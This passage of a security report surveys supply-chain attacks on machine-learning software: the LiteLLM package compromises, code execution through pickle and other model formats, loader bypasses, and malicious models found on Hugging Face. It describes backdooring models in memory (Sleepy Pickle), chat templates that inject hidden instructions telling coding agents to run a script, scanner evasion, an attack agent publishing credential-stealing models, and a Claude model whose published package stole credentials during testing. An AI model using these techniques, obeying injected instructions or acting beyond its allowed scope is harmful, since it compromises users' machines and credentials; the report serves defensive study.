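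The attacker now had owner-level access to every LiteLLM repository but wanted to avoid attention, so they added code to side branches of internal repositories. GitHub's build system ran the code and revealed the secrets stored there. This gave the attacker two more tokens, belonging to engineers who could approve changes, so they could make a change from one account and approve it from another.

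The attacker next tried to make the release system fetch its source code from a repository they controlled. They could not approve this change with the stolen engineer accounts because the rules for that part of the system were too strict. So they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change directly, which was more likely to attract attention.

Publishing a release normally required one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could publish one. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the relaxed rule was not decisive, because someone with the owner's token could have removed the restriction anyway.

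The malicious package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. The LiteLLM team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the package was unavailable by 13:23, about an hour and three quarters after it appeared. The team did not finish removing the container images from Docker Hub, a public site for sharing them, until 14:20 because it had to wake the people with access. Some of the images were online for about two and a half hours.

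Park's summary gives Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. This figure includes automated copies by mirror sites and build systems, so it is not the number of infected machines. The summary also repeats LiteLLM's early belief that the attacker found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed server. Jensen and Wang's report, published later that day, replaces that explanation.

### Malware that runs whenever Python starts

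The October malware could run even when a program did not use LiteLLM. Python has *start-up hooks*, files that it processes automatically before running a program. One kind has the extension `.pth` and sits in the folder where pip installs packages. As StepSecurity explains, Python executes any line in such a file that begins with `import`. Another kind is a file called `sitecustomize.py`. Both have legitimate uses, such as configuring an installation for everyone who shares it.

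Version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM installed both kinds. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) identify start-up hooks, credential theft and remote code loading as the main parts of the attack in their analysis for Microsoft, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. If an engineer had installed this version of LiteLLM alongside PyTorch, a training script that never imported it would still have started the malware.

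Using pip to remove the package could run the malware again, because pip is itself a Python program. Park therefore advises affected users to delete the malicious files before using pip to reinstall a clean version. Keeping LiteLLM in its own Python environment would have stopped the hooks from loading into a training job in another environment, but the malware could still have read any files its account could open.

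Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes two parts. The first searched the machine for credentials, encrypted them and sent them to `litellm.dev`, a domain that LiteLLM did not own. According to Park, someone had registered it on 13 October, three days after the theft of the owner's token. The stolen material included:

- passwords and cookies saved in web browsers, SSH keys and command histories
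- credentials for cloud services, GitHub and container systems
- credentials for AI tools such as Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor, and tokens for the model-sharing site Hugging Face
- environment variables from every process the malware could read
- the model-provider keys in a LiteLLM gateway's database, if the malware could reach it.

The second part gave the attacker continuing access on Linux and macOS. It ran in the background. Every hour, it looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, searched for credentials again, and downloaded and ran code from that server. Removing LiteLLM 1.107.0 from PyPI did not stop this on machines where it was already installed.

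### Did the October attack change any models or data?

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attack altered a model or a dataset. The first part of the malware only copied information, and Jensen and Wang found that, inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker mainly wanted keys for model services. Such keys let a thief run models at someone else's expense or sell that access.

However, the accounts don't establish that every affected machine was left unchanged, because the second part could run whatever code the attacker sent. Code running in a training process could alter the loss or the weights, as the previous section explained. The stolen credentials could also cause harm later. For instance, a thief could use a Hugging Face token with upload permission to replace the owner's published models without returning to the infected machine. Owners therefore need to cancel every credential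 the machine could reach, as well as remove the malware.

### What would pinned versions have stopped?

*Pinning* a package means telling pip to install one exact version. A stricter pin also records a hash of the package file, so pip rejects a file with different contents. Signatures confirm who released a file. The table compares how pins and signatures would probably have worked if users had set them up beforehand.

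| Case | Pin to an earlier version | Pin with a hash | Require the official signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike package | No, if the developer pinned the wrong name | No, if the developer recorded the wrong package's hash | Only if the developer knew who should have signed it |
| `torchtriton` | Only if the malicious copy had a different version number | Yes, if the hash came from PyTorch's own copy | Yes, if PyTorch had signed its copy |
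| LiteLLM, March | Yes | Yes | Yes, if LiteLLM had signed its packages in the official pipeline |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes | Yes | No, because the official pipeline produced the release |

The March attack is direct evidence that pinning helps. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned dependencies, and its users were not affected. People who ran `pip install litellm` without a version number during the attack could get the malware. LiteLLM warned that others might have received it by installing a package that required LiteLLM without specifying a version. Engineers therefore need to pin indirect dependencies as well as the packages they choose.

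Container tags can look safer than they are, because a tag such as `main-stable` is only a label that the publisher can move to a new image. In October the attacker's images appeared under the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, as well as the version number. To get the same image every time, a user has to specify its digest, a hash of its contents. In March, attackers exploited the same weakness in Trivy's add-on by moving its version tags to malicious code.

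A hash only shows that a file matches the one someone recorded. An engineer who upgraded to LiteLLM 1.107.0 while it was online and then recorded its hash would have pinned the malware. Python packages also list their own files, but checking the installed files against that list would not have revealed the malware. Singh found the three malicious files on the list, because the build system had treated them as part of the package.

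Pinning also delays security fixes. When LiteLLM recommended staying on version 1.106.2 after the October attack, it already planned to disclose a separate vulnerability on 27 October. Users who kept the old version would soon need to check whether it was vulnerable.

Another option is to wait before installing new releases. A one-day delay would have avoided the two malicious LiteLLM releases and the package from Claude Mythos 5, which was online for about an hour, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One day would not have been enough for `torchtriton`, which affected users for about five days. Waiting also depends on someone else finding the malware first. Security companies that test new packages automatically can do this, but one of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package belonged to such a company, and the package stole credentials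 from it.

### Why a valid signature did not help

A signature would have been useful in March, when the attacker bypassed the official pipeline. In October, LiteLLM's own system built the container image from the attacker's source code. The image's signature was genuine, but it showed only that LiteLLM's system had produced the image. Trusted Publishing had the same limitation, because the upload came from the build process that PyPI was configured to trust.

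In November LiteLLM switched to *keyless* signing, which uses a build system's identity to obtain a short-lived signing credential, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Keyless signing alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker could still have used the real build system to produce the release.

Comparing the package with its public source code would have been more informative. LiteLLM's published source code for version 1.107.0 contained none of the three malicious files. Singh found one added line in the package's build settings that told the build tool to include the folder containing those files. After the March attack, LiteLLM audited earlier releases by making the same comparison.

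An automatic comparison would also have to allow for harmless differences. Singh found four other edited files in the malicious release, but legitimate LiteLLM releases had the same edits. The version number in the public source tagged as 1.107.0 was 1.108.0, and most of the package matched a later copy of the source. A tool that reported every mismatch would have flagged LiteLLM's legitimate releases too, and users might have learned to ignore its warnings.

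## Why can loading a model file run someone else's code?

Some model formats store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights, and a program that loads such a file carries out those instructions. An engineer who has pinned every package may therefore still run a stranger's code by loading a downloaded model. The best-known example of such a format is Python's pickle. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest *model hub* (a public site for sharing models and datasets). In March 2025, about 45% of those with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file.

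### A pickle file is a small program

*Deserialisation* means rebuilding an object, such as a model, from a stored file. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for doing this, which Python follows in order. Python keeps the unfinished pieces on a *stack*, a pile where items go on and come off at the top. Some instructions put a simple value, such as a number or text, on the stack. Others import a function or class by name, create an object, set its properties or call a function. When the instructions end, the item on top of the stack is the rebuilt object.

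Pickle needs function calls because plain values can't describe every Python object. A class can therefore name a function that rebuilds its objects, and pickle writes that name into the file along with the function's arguments. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a small library with a function called `read_weights_to_tensor`, which reads a file of weights and returns a *tensor*, an array of numbers. Loading a saved tensor would go roughly like this:

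| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import the function `read_weights_to_tensor` | The function |
| 2 | Add the text `weights.bin` | The function, the text |
| 3 | Turn the text into a list of arguments | The function, its arguments |
| 4 | Call the function with those arguments | The tensor |
| 5 | Stop and return the top item | Empty |

In step 1, a hostile file would import a different function, such as Python's function for running operating-system commands. Step 2 would supply the command, and step 4 would be the same.

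The call happens before the program gets anything back, so checking afterwards that the result is a model can't prevent it. The check may well pass, because an attacker can add these steps to a genuine model file and let the rest load normally.

A malicious pickle file runs code through a feature that ordinary pickle files also use, whereas the malicious GGUF files described earlier rely on bugs. Python's developers therefore can't patch the problem without removing that feature.

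PyTorch checkpoints need very little of pickle's ability to call functions. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a standard checkpoint is a ZIP archive in which one file, `data.pkl`, holds the pickle instructions and a separate folder usually holds the raw numbers. PyTorch recommends saving only a *state dict*, a table that matches names to arrays of weights, instead of the whole model object. Rebuilding this table takes only a handful of functions, so it is practical for a loader to block all others.

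### Sleepy Pickle

Attackers usually use code in a pickle file against the machine, for example to steal passwords. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a technique from 2024, called Sleepy Pickle, that uses the code against the model:

1. The attacker takes a pickle file that contains a genuine model and adds instructions to it.
2. The victim loads the file, and the original instructions rebuild the genuine model.
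3. The added code changes the model in memory. It can overwrite some of the weights or replace one of the model's functions.
4. The victim's program receives the altered model and uses it as usual.

The researchers demonstrated this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model with about 1.5 billion weights. They wanted it to assert that drinking bleach cures the flu while keeping its other knowledge. To find the change, they adapted Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for altering a single fact in a language model. In its standard form, ROME changes one table of weights, $W$, to

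$$W' = W + uv^{\top},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers. In GPT-2-XL that table has 6,400 × 1,600 entries, more than ten million, but $u$ and $v$ contain only 8,000 numbers between them. An edit like this can therefore fit in a very small addition to the file. Trail of Bits put the added size at under 0.1%.

In a second demonstration, the added code replaced the function that runs the model. The new function recorded what users typed and revealed it to anyone who entered a secret word. In a third, the added code inserted malicious links into the model's summaries of web pages. The researchers show examples of all three attacks but give no success rates, and they don't measure how much the bleach edit affected GPT-2-XL's other answers.

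Attacking the model can be more practical than attacking the machine. Code in a pickle file runs on a computer the attacker has probably never seen, where a firewall or restricted account may block whatever it tries next. But the model is already in the same process, so the code can alter it directly. If the altered model gives bad medical advice or reveals stolen text, the application delivers that output to users as a normal answer, so blocking unexpected network connections doesn't help.

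The attack on running models by Costales and colleagues, described earlier, needed administrator rights to edit weights in another process. Sleepy Pickle does not need those rights, because the victim's own process runs the attacker's code.

The weights in the attacker's file can also be identical to the official ones, because the harmful code changes them only after they load. That code can even be in a separate file, since any pickle file that the same program loads could alter the model, including one that seems to hold only settings. In the GPT-2-XL demonstration, the code checked the computer's time zone before acting, so someone testing the file in another part of the world might have seen nothing wrong.

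The altered weights exist only in memory, but the pickle file on the disk still contains the added instructions unless someone deletes it. Trail of Bits therefore goes too far in saying that the exploit leaves no trace on the disk. An owner with a trusted hash of the original file could detect the tampering, because this file would have a different hash. The change to the weights could also become permanent if an engineer loaded the altered model, trained it further and saved it, because the new checkpoint would contain the altered weights and no longer need the code.

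### What the other formats allow

Formats differ in how much a file can make the loading program do. The table leaves out memory-safety errors, which can occur in any format's loader.

| Format | What it stores | Can loading or running it execute code? | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch checkpoint (pickle) | Weights and instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, on loading, unless the loader restricts the instructions | Flaws in the restricted loader, and programs that turn it off |
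| TorchScript | Weights, pickle files and the model's code | Yes, because it includes code for the model's calculations | Flaws in the software that limits what this code can do |
| Keras and HDF5 | Weights and a description of the layers, sometimes with Python code | Yes, if the loader accepts custom code | Loaders that fail to apply their own restrictions |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, within TensorFlow's operations, some of which read or write files | Stolen or overwritten files |
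| ONNX | Weights and a graph of operations | Standard operations only calculate; custom ones need separately installed code | Hostile extensions, and references to files outside the model's folder |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, a vocabulary and often a chat template | Not by design, but the program has to run the template | Unsafe handling of the template, or hidden text in prompts |
| safetensors | Weights with their names, types and shapes | No | Backdoored weights, and code elsewhere in the repository |

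TorchScript was PyTorch's way to save a model so that it could run without its original Python program. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists Python source files and pickle files among the contents of a TorchScript file. PyTorch (2025) now tells developers to use `torch.export` instead, but ez-lbz (2026) reported in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize* that the `torch.export` loader could fall back to unrestricted pickle if a setting in the file enabled it. Whoever made the file could therefore remove the restrictions on how a victim's program loaded it.

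Keras, a library for building models, has long saved them in HDF5, a general format for storing arrays. A Keras model can include a *Lambda layer*, which runs a Python function written by the developer, and Keras saves the function's compiled code with the model. Newer versions have a safe mode that refuses to load such code unless the user allows it. Two flaws recorded in 2025 bypassed this mode. In one, the description of the layers could name other Python functions to call (CVE-2025-1550), and in the other, safe mode had no effect on HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905).

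A SavedModel file describes a model as a graph of TensorFlow operations. Most do arithmetic, but some read or write files, for example to load images. An attacker can build a model that uses these operations to copy a private file into its output, or to overwrite any dataset or checkpoint that the program's account has permission to change. An attacker can corrupt another model this way with a single file write and no Python code. Kellas and colleagues say that SavedModel and ONNX both permit operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, but they know of no real attacks that did so.

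ONNX is more limited because its standard operations only perform calculations. But an ONNX file can store its weights in separate files and refer to them by path. The loader must check that these paths stay inside the model's folder, or a model file could cause it to read other files on the machine.

A GGUF file can carry hostile code in its *chat template*, which arranges a conversation in the layout the model expects, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The template is written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops. In Python, a Jinja template can reach other parts of the program that runs it, unless the program uses a restricted mode. `llama-cpp-python`, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, did not restrict templates, so a hostile one could run code (CVE-2024-34359). The package's developers fixed this in 2024.

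Kellas and colleagues write that GGUF has no known dangerous operations. That is a fair description of the format, since the mistake was in a program that used it, but loading a hostile file could still harm the user. Even a restricted template can add a hidden instruction to the prompt whenever a message contains a chosen word, which gives the model a backdoor without changing any weights.

### Safetensors

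Hugging Face created safetensors to share weights in a form that cannot run code (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). A file starts with a short text description of each array, including its name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything, so a loader has nothing to restrict. Hugging Face handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026.

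PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as released with PyTorch 2.6, calls safetensors the safest option but also the one that supports the least. For example, a safetensors file can't store a custom Python object. That limitation matters little to someone who only wants to share weights, and many leading developers have accepted it. Kellas and colleagues found that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released recent language models as safetensors.

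People who adapted those models often reintroduced pickle. The researchers saw fine-tuned versions with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. A program that loads the safe weights and then opens the settings file is again exposed to malicious code.

Many repositories also keep the same model in both formats. Kellas and colleagues counted about 1.7 billion monthly downloads of these repositories, compared with more than 400 million for those that offered only pickle. The larger figure doesn't show how many people loaded a pickle file, since some programs will have loaded the safetensors copy instead.

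### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's main safeguard for files still in pickle format is a setting called `weights_only`. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains in *BC-Breaking Change* that it replaces Python's pickle machine with a stricter one. The stricter machine imports nothing new and calls only functions and classes on an approved list, which covers what a state dict needs. In the example above, it would stop at step 1 with an error unless someone had added `read_weights_to_tensor` to the list. PyTorch introduced the setting in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in version 2.6.

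For more than two years, security advice treated this setting as sufficient protection against malicious checkpoints. *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025) then showed that PyTorch's loading function still accepted TorchScript files when the setting was on. The approved list limited what pickle could call, but a TorchScript file contains its own code, and a different part of PyTorch handles it. Zhou and Song found several flaws in that part and used them to run code of their choice.

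OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. It therefore exposed users who had turned the setting on as a precaution before it became the default.

A second flaw, a memory-safety error, followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the restricted loader did not check that the stated size of an array matched the data in the file, and it let some instructions act on the wrong type of object. A crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0.

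PyTorch's handling of the second flaw was confusing. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes what looks like the same mismatch in array sizes. The security company Cato Networks reported it on 23 December 2025, and the report was closed as out of scope on 29 January, two days after the public advisory for the flaw appeared. The advisory credits Zhou with the discovery.

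PyTorch's current documentation makes a more modest claim, that weights-only loading narrows the opportunities for running code. According to the documentation, a file can still crash the program and may still be able to corrupt memory. A file can also load correctly and cause harm later, for instance if the program uses numbers from the file as positions in a sparse array. The vLLM flaw described earlier worked in much the same way.

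### When the safe setting blocks good models

A safeguard that rejects legitimate files gives people a reason to turn it off. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the weights-only loader would reject. The error message explains how to approve the missing functions. It also says that turning off the weights-only setting will probably work, but that users should do this only for files from a trusted source.

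Some libraries make this choice for their users. The text-analysis library flair turned off weights-only loading because its own models failed with it on. Its users would not see a warning, because they call flair's loading function rather than calling PyTorch's directly.

Other libraries have loaded checkpoints unsafely. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes this flaw in NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for recommendation systems, where a malicious checkpoint could run code with administrator rights. In July 2026, *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) reported a similar flaw in a widely used collection of image models, fixed in version 1.0.26. An owner who can't inspect every library can set an environment variable, `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, that makes every call to PyTorch's loading function use the restricted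 loader, though some legitimate models will then stop working.

### PickleBall

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, is designed to reject fewer harmless models by making a separate list of approved classes for each kind of model. A flair model and an image detector need different classes, so a single fixed list will leave out classes that some libraries need.

PickleBall works out what to allow from the library's source code, before anyone opens the untrusted file. It starts with the class of model that the user expects. If that class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall approves the function. Otherwise it approves the class itself and repeats the process for the class's subclasses and the types of its properties. It keeps one list of names that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that the file may call.

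Source code doesn't always show everything a legitimate model contains, because Python lets programs add properties to an object at any time. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall therefore inserts a dummy object and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many of the unexpected items are leftover training records that the model doesn't need to answer requests.

In tests on 84 malicious files and 252 benign models from 16 libraries, PickleBall blocked all the malicious files but also stopped 51 benign models (20.2%) from loading or working properly. PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked all 84 malicious files but refused 95 benign models (37.7%).

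| Library | Benign models | Weights-only loader accepted | PickleBall accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (image recognition) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| flair (text analysis) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| All | 252 | 157 | 201 |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, because some files referred to a class as `models.common.Conv` where PickleBall expected `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. For the other 14 libraries, PickleBall accepted 182 of 189 models, or 96%. It did worse than PyTorch's loader on MeloTTS because two MeloTTS models opened another pickle file while running and PickleBall blocked something in it.

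PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files is less informative than it sounds, because none of the 84 files was designed to defeat it. Scanners had flagged 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. All 84 called functions that don't belong in a model. An attacker who knew about PickleBall would look for ways to do harm using the functions it approves.

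PickleBall also allows far more than a typical model uses. Models for FlagEmbedding, a text-search library, imported 4 names and called 2 functions, but PickleBall allowed 773 imports and 61 calls. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether someone could combine approved calls into an attack. Trail of Bits is more pessimistic and says that dedicated attackers can get around restricted loaders in practice. The 2025 PyTorch bypass only partly supports that view, because it avoided the approved list instead of defeating it.

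Even so, PickleBall looks like an improvement for people who must load pickle files from one of these libraries. It prepared the lists in a median of 14 seconds and added less than 2% to the median loading time. The main obstacle is manual work. The researchers edited some of the libraries by hand before their tool could analyse them, so a new user shouldn't expect the same results without similar effort.

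### Asking before running a repository's code

A model in a safe format can still come with hostile code. Some models have a design that the loading library doesn't support, so their developers put the necessary Python code in the repository with the weights. Hugging Face's libraries run this code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. Otherwise, loading stops with an error.

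The option protects people only if the software lets them decide whether to turn it on. Cherny found that several import tools in NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for training language models, had the option permanently switched on. Anyone who used one of these tools to import a model from Hugging Face also ran whatever Python code came with the model, without seeing a warning.

The check can also be in the wrong place. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described how a repository could run code without the user's consent through diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio generators. The library first downloaded the repository and checked whether it required custom code. A later step searched the downloaded files again and loaded any code it found, without repeating the check. Three CVE entries cover the ways to make the later step load code that the check missed.

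In CVE-2026-44827, if the user didn't name a custom code file, the variable for its name contained Python's empty value, `None`. The second step converted this value to text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The check didn't make this conversion, so a repository that contained `None.py` could run code on any machine that loaded the repository. The model could still work normally, and only someone who read the repository's file list would see anything odd.

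CVE-2026-45804 arose because the library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in two requests, each of which took the newest version. An attacker who changed the repository between the requests could pass the check with a harmless configuration and then deliver a hostile one. The requests were only about 0.3 seconds apart, and the attack failed if the user already had the files. Zaban and Shani argue that the owner of a popular repository could make the change repeatedly and compromise a small share of downloads.

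**CVE-2026-44513** covers three cases that the GitHub user Vancir reported. In one, a user took a model from one repository and custom code from another, but the library looked for the code only in the first. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a local folder, so the library skipped the download step and the check inside it.

The first flaw was the most dangerous because the victim only had to load a repository. In two of Vancir's cases, the attacker has to persuade the user to name the attacker's repository as a source of code.

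OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* gives the better explanation, that the check belonged at the point where the library loads code. Hugging Face moved it there in diffusers version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, about three months before the full account appeared. Zaban and Shani instead trace every case to a delay between checking something and using it. That describes the two-request flaw well, but `None.py` would have worked even if nothing had changed between the steps.

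Users can also specify an exact version of a repository. Both requests then fetch the same files, which should prevent the attack on the 0.3-second gap. Specifying a version would not have helped against `None.py` if that version already contained the file.

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and many other kinds of model, had a related weakness that affected users who had agreed to run a repository's code. Some of its loading functions recorded which version of the repository they had checked but then fetched the newest version of the code. A reputable author could therefore show users harmless code and briefly replace it with something else. The library printed a warning about the new file but still ran it.

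A separate flaw in Transformers left unapproved code on the disk without running it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT Coordination Center, 2026, VU#456290) covers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. A repository can supply its own code for generating text. When a program tried to load that code, the library saved a copy in the user's cache before asking for consent. If the user refused, the library did not run the code, but the file stayed in the cache.

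That is much less serious than the diffusers flaws, but loading a model the user does trust might later pick up the leftover file from the cache. CERT/CC presents this as a possibility and does not describe a working attack. No patch was available when it published the note on 1 September 2026, so it advised users to inspect the cache from time to time or clear it.

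## How common are malicious models on public hubs, and do scanners catch them?

Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model, including one that runs hostile code when someone loads it. Hugging Face checks uploads with several *scanners*, tools that look for malicious content in files. Three large searches give some idea of how many malicious models are on the hub despite these checks.

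*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a tool that ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the financial technology company Ant Group. MalHug takes files apart without running them and traces what any code inside would do. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, which runs each model and records its system calls. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan by Malspark for tampering in GGUF files.

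| | MalHug | ModelShield | Malspark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 705,991 models on Hugging Face in July 2024 | 145,000 models that people uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026 | All 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 |
| Looked for | Malicious code in pickle files and Keras models | Harmful behaviour when a model loads or runs | Altered chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files |
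| Found | 91 | 41, all on Hugging Face | 5 |

### Why the counts don't compare

MalHug found one malicious model in about every 7,800 it searched, ModelShield one in 3,500 and Malspark one in 650,000. The almost 200-fold difference between ModelShield's rate in spring 2026 and Malspark's that autumn doesn't show that malicious models became rarer, because Malspark counted something different. Of ModelShield's 41 finds, 29 were still on Hugging Face in September, but none of those 29 is among Malspark's five.

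The searches also covered different periods. MalHug examined repositories still online after more than two years of uploads, so it missed any malware that Hugging Face had already removed. ModelShield checked recent uploads, leaving less time for other people to find and report malicious ones. About 133,000 of the repositories in MalHug's total contained no model, which lowers its reported rate.

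None of the three counts covers everything on the hub. MalHug also searched 176,386 datasets and found nine with malicious loading scripts, which Hugging Face's library ran by default when someone loaded the dataset. One script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Attackers also misuse Spaces, the hub's service for hosting small web applications. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Spaces that advertised fake game cheats, all of which a search of model repositories would miss.

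### Tests and working malware

Most of the 41 models ModelShield found were probably researchers' tests. Thirty-five have names that present them as security tests, usually with words such as "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution). Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41, and only six models had any downloads. Money may be one reason for these uploads. The security company Protect AI pays rewards for new flaws in model files, and one of the 41 models has the reward programme's initials in its name.

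Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. They kept ModelShield running until 19 August, scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they describe as real-world malware. So only a small share of the malicious models were working malware, at least among the kinds of attack ModelShield can detect.

Zhao and colleagues also found researchers' experiments among their results, but a research label alone is not enough to identify one. An account called star23 had published ten models marked "for research use", with warnings not to download them. The models still opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's machine that lets someone else run commands on it. The connections went to addresses in several countries, including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Anyone who ignored the warning would have been exposed, whatever the uploader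 intended.

Download counts don't separate tests from attacks either. The most downloaded of ModelShield's 41 finds, with 192 downloads, was openly labeled a scanner bypass. One of the two malware samples had 108 downloads and the other had none.

### What the campaigns did

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models to Hugging Face, which removed them within 24 hours. Each model contained a reverse shell at the start of a pickle file. The files were compressed in a format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. ReversingLabs published its findings in February and named the technique nullifAI. It thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a trap for ordinary users, partly because they did not imitate a popular model.

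Later attackers tried harder to attract victims. In May 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it included a Python script that downloaded and ran password-stealing malware on Windows. Users had to start the script themselves. The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the attackers may have inflated these figures to make the model look trustworthy. Six other repositories used a similar script.

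A campaign that began in September 2026 sought computing power. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises research by Pluto Security, which found 31 repositories under seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2 and aimed at people who run models on GPU servers. If a victim allowed a repository's own code to run, that code started before any weights loaded.

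The most popular of these repositories contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, and a later one could break out of a container and take over the host. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts after Pluto Security complained, but another 19 repositories appeared within days.

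Together the fake Qwen2 models had more than 32,000 downloads, although Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. Other evidence suggests a smaller operation. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Pluto Security also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened.

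On 24 November 2026 an AI agent published credential-stealing models and exposed its own secrets in the process. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report on the case, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. The agent belonged to ARTEX, an AI system for carrying out attacks, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

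The agent's fake Llama model had the same hostile code in Python files and in two pickle files, and its chat template also tried to run code. The code collected environment variables and access tokens, then uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. The upload would look to a network monitor like ordinary traffic to a site the machine already used. Fourteen seconds after publication, the code ran on the agent's own machine and uploaded its OpenAI key and database password.

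Five hours later the same account published another fake model with no weights and no pickle file, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from a real victim.

Malspark's five models, which Düzgün described three days later, did contain working language models. An account called Mir2k had published two of them with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. Programs that load GGUF files don't read that part of the file, so the hidden program did nothing by itself. On 26 November the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every answer with a command to extract and start the hidden program. A user still had to copy the command and run it.

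The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), when a user's message contained the words "What is", their templates added a false system instruction, hidden from the user, for the agent to download and run a script.

The five models had 2,428 downloads, again an upper limit on the number of people affected. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of these, and anyone who downloaded either model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that would start it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an identical copy of one timdedid file on Ollama's model site, with 173 downloads.

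The people who uploaded all these models used their own accounts. An intruder also broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### Why lists of forbidden functions fail

Most scanners are *static*, meaning they examine a file without loading it. For a pickle file, a static scanner reads the instructions and checks the names of any functions they would import against a list. This can be a *denylist* of forbidden functions, such as those that run operating-system commands, or an *allowlist* of approved functions, in which case the scanner flags everything else.

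Denylists fail because Python has many ways to do the same thing. A library may contain a harmless-looking function that passes its input to a forbidden one, and the pickle file needs to name only the harmless-looking one. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched Python's standard library and common machine-learning packages for such functions and found 133 that an attacker could use. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

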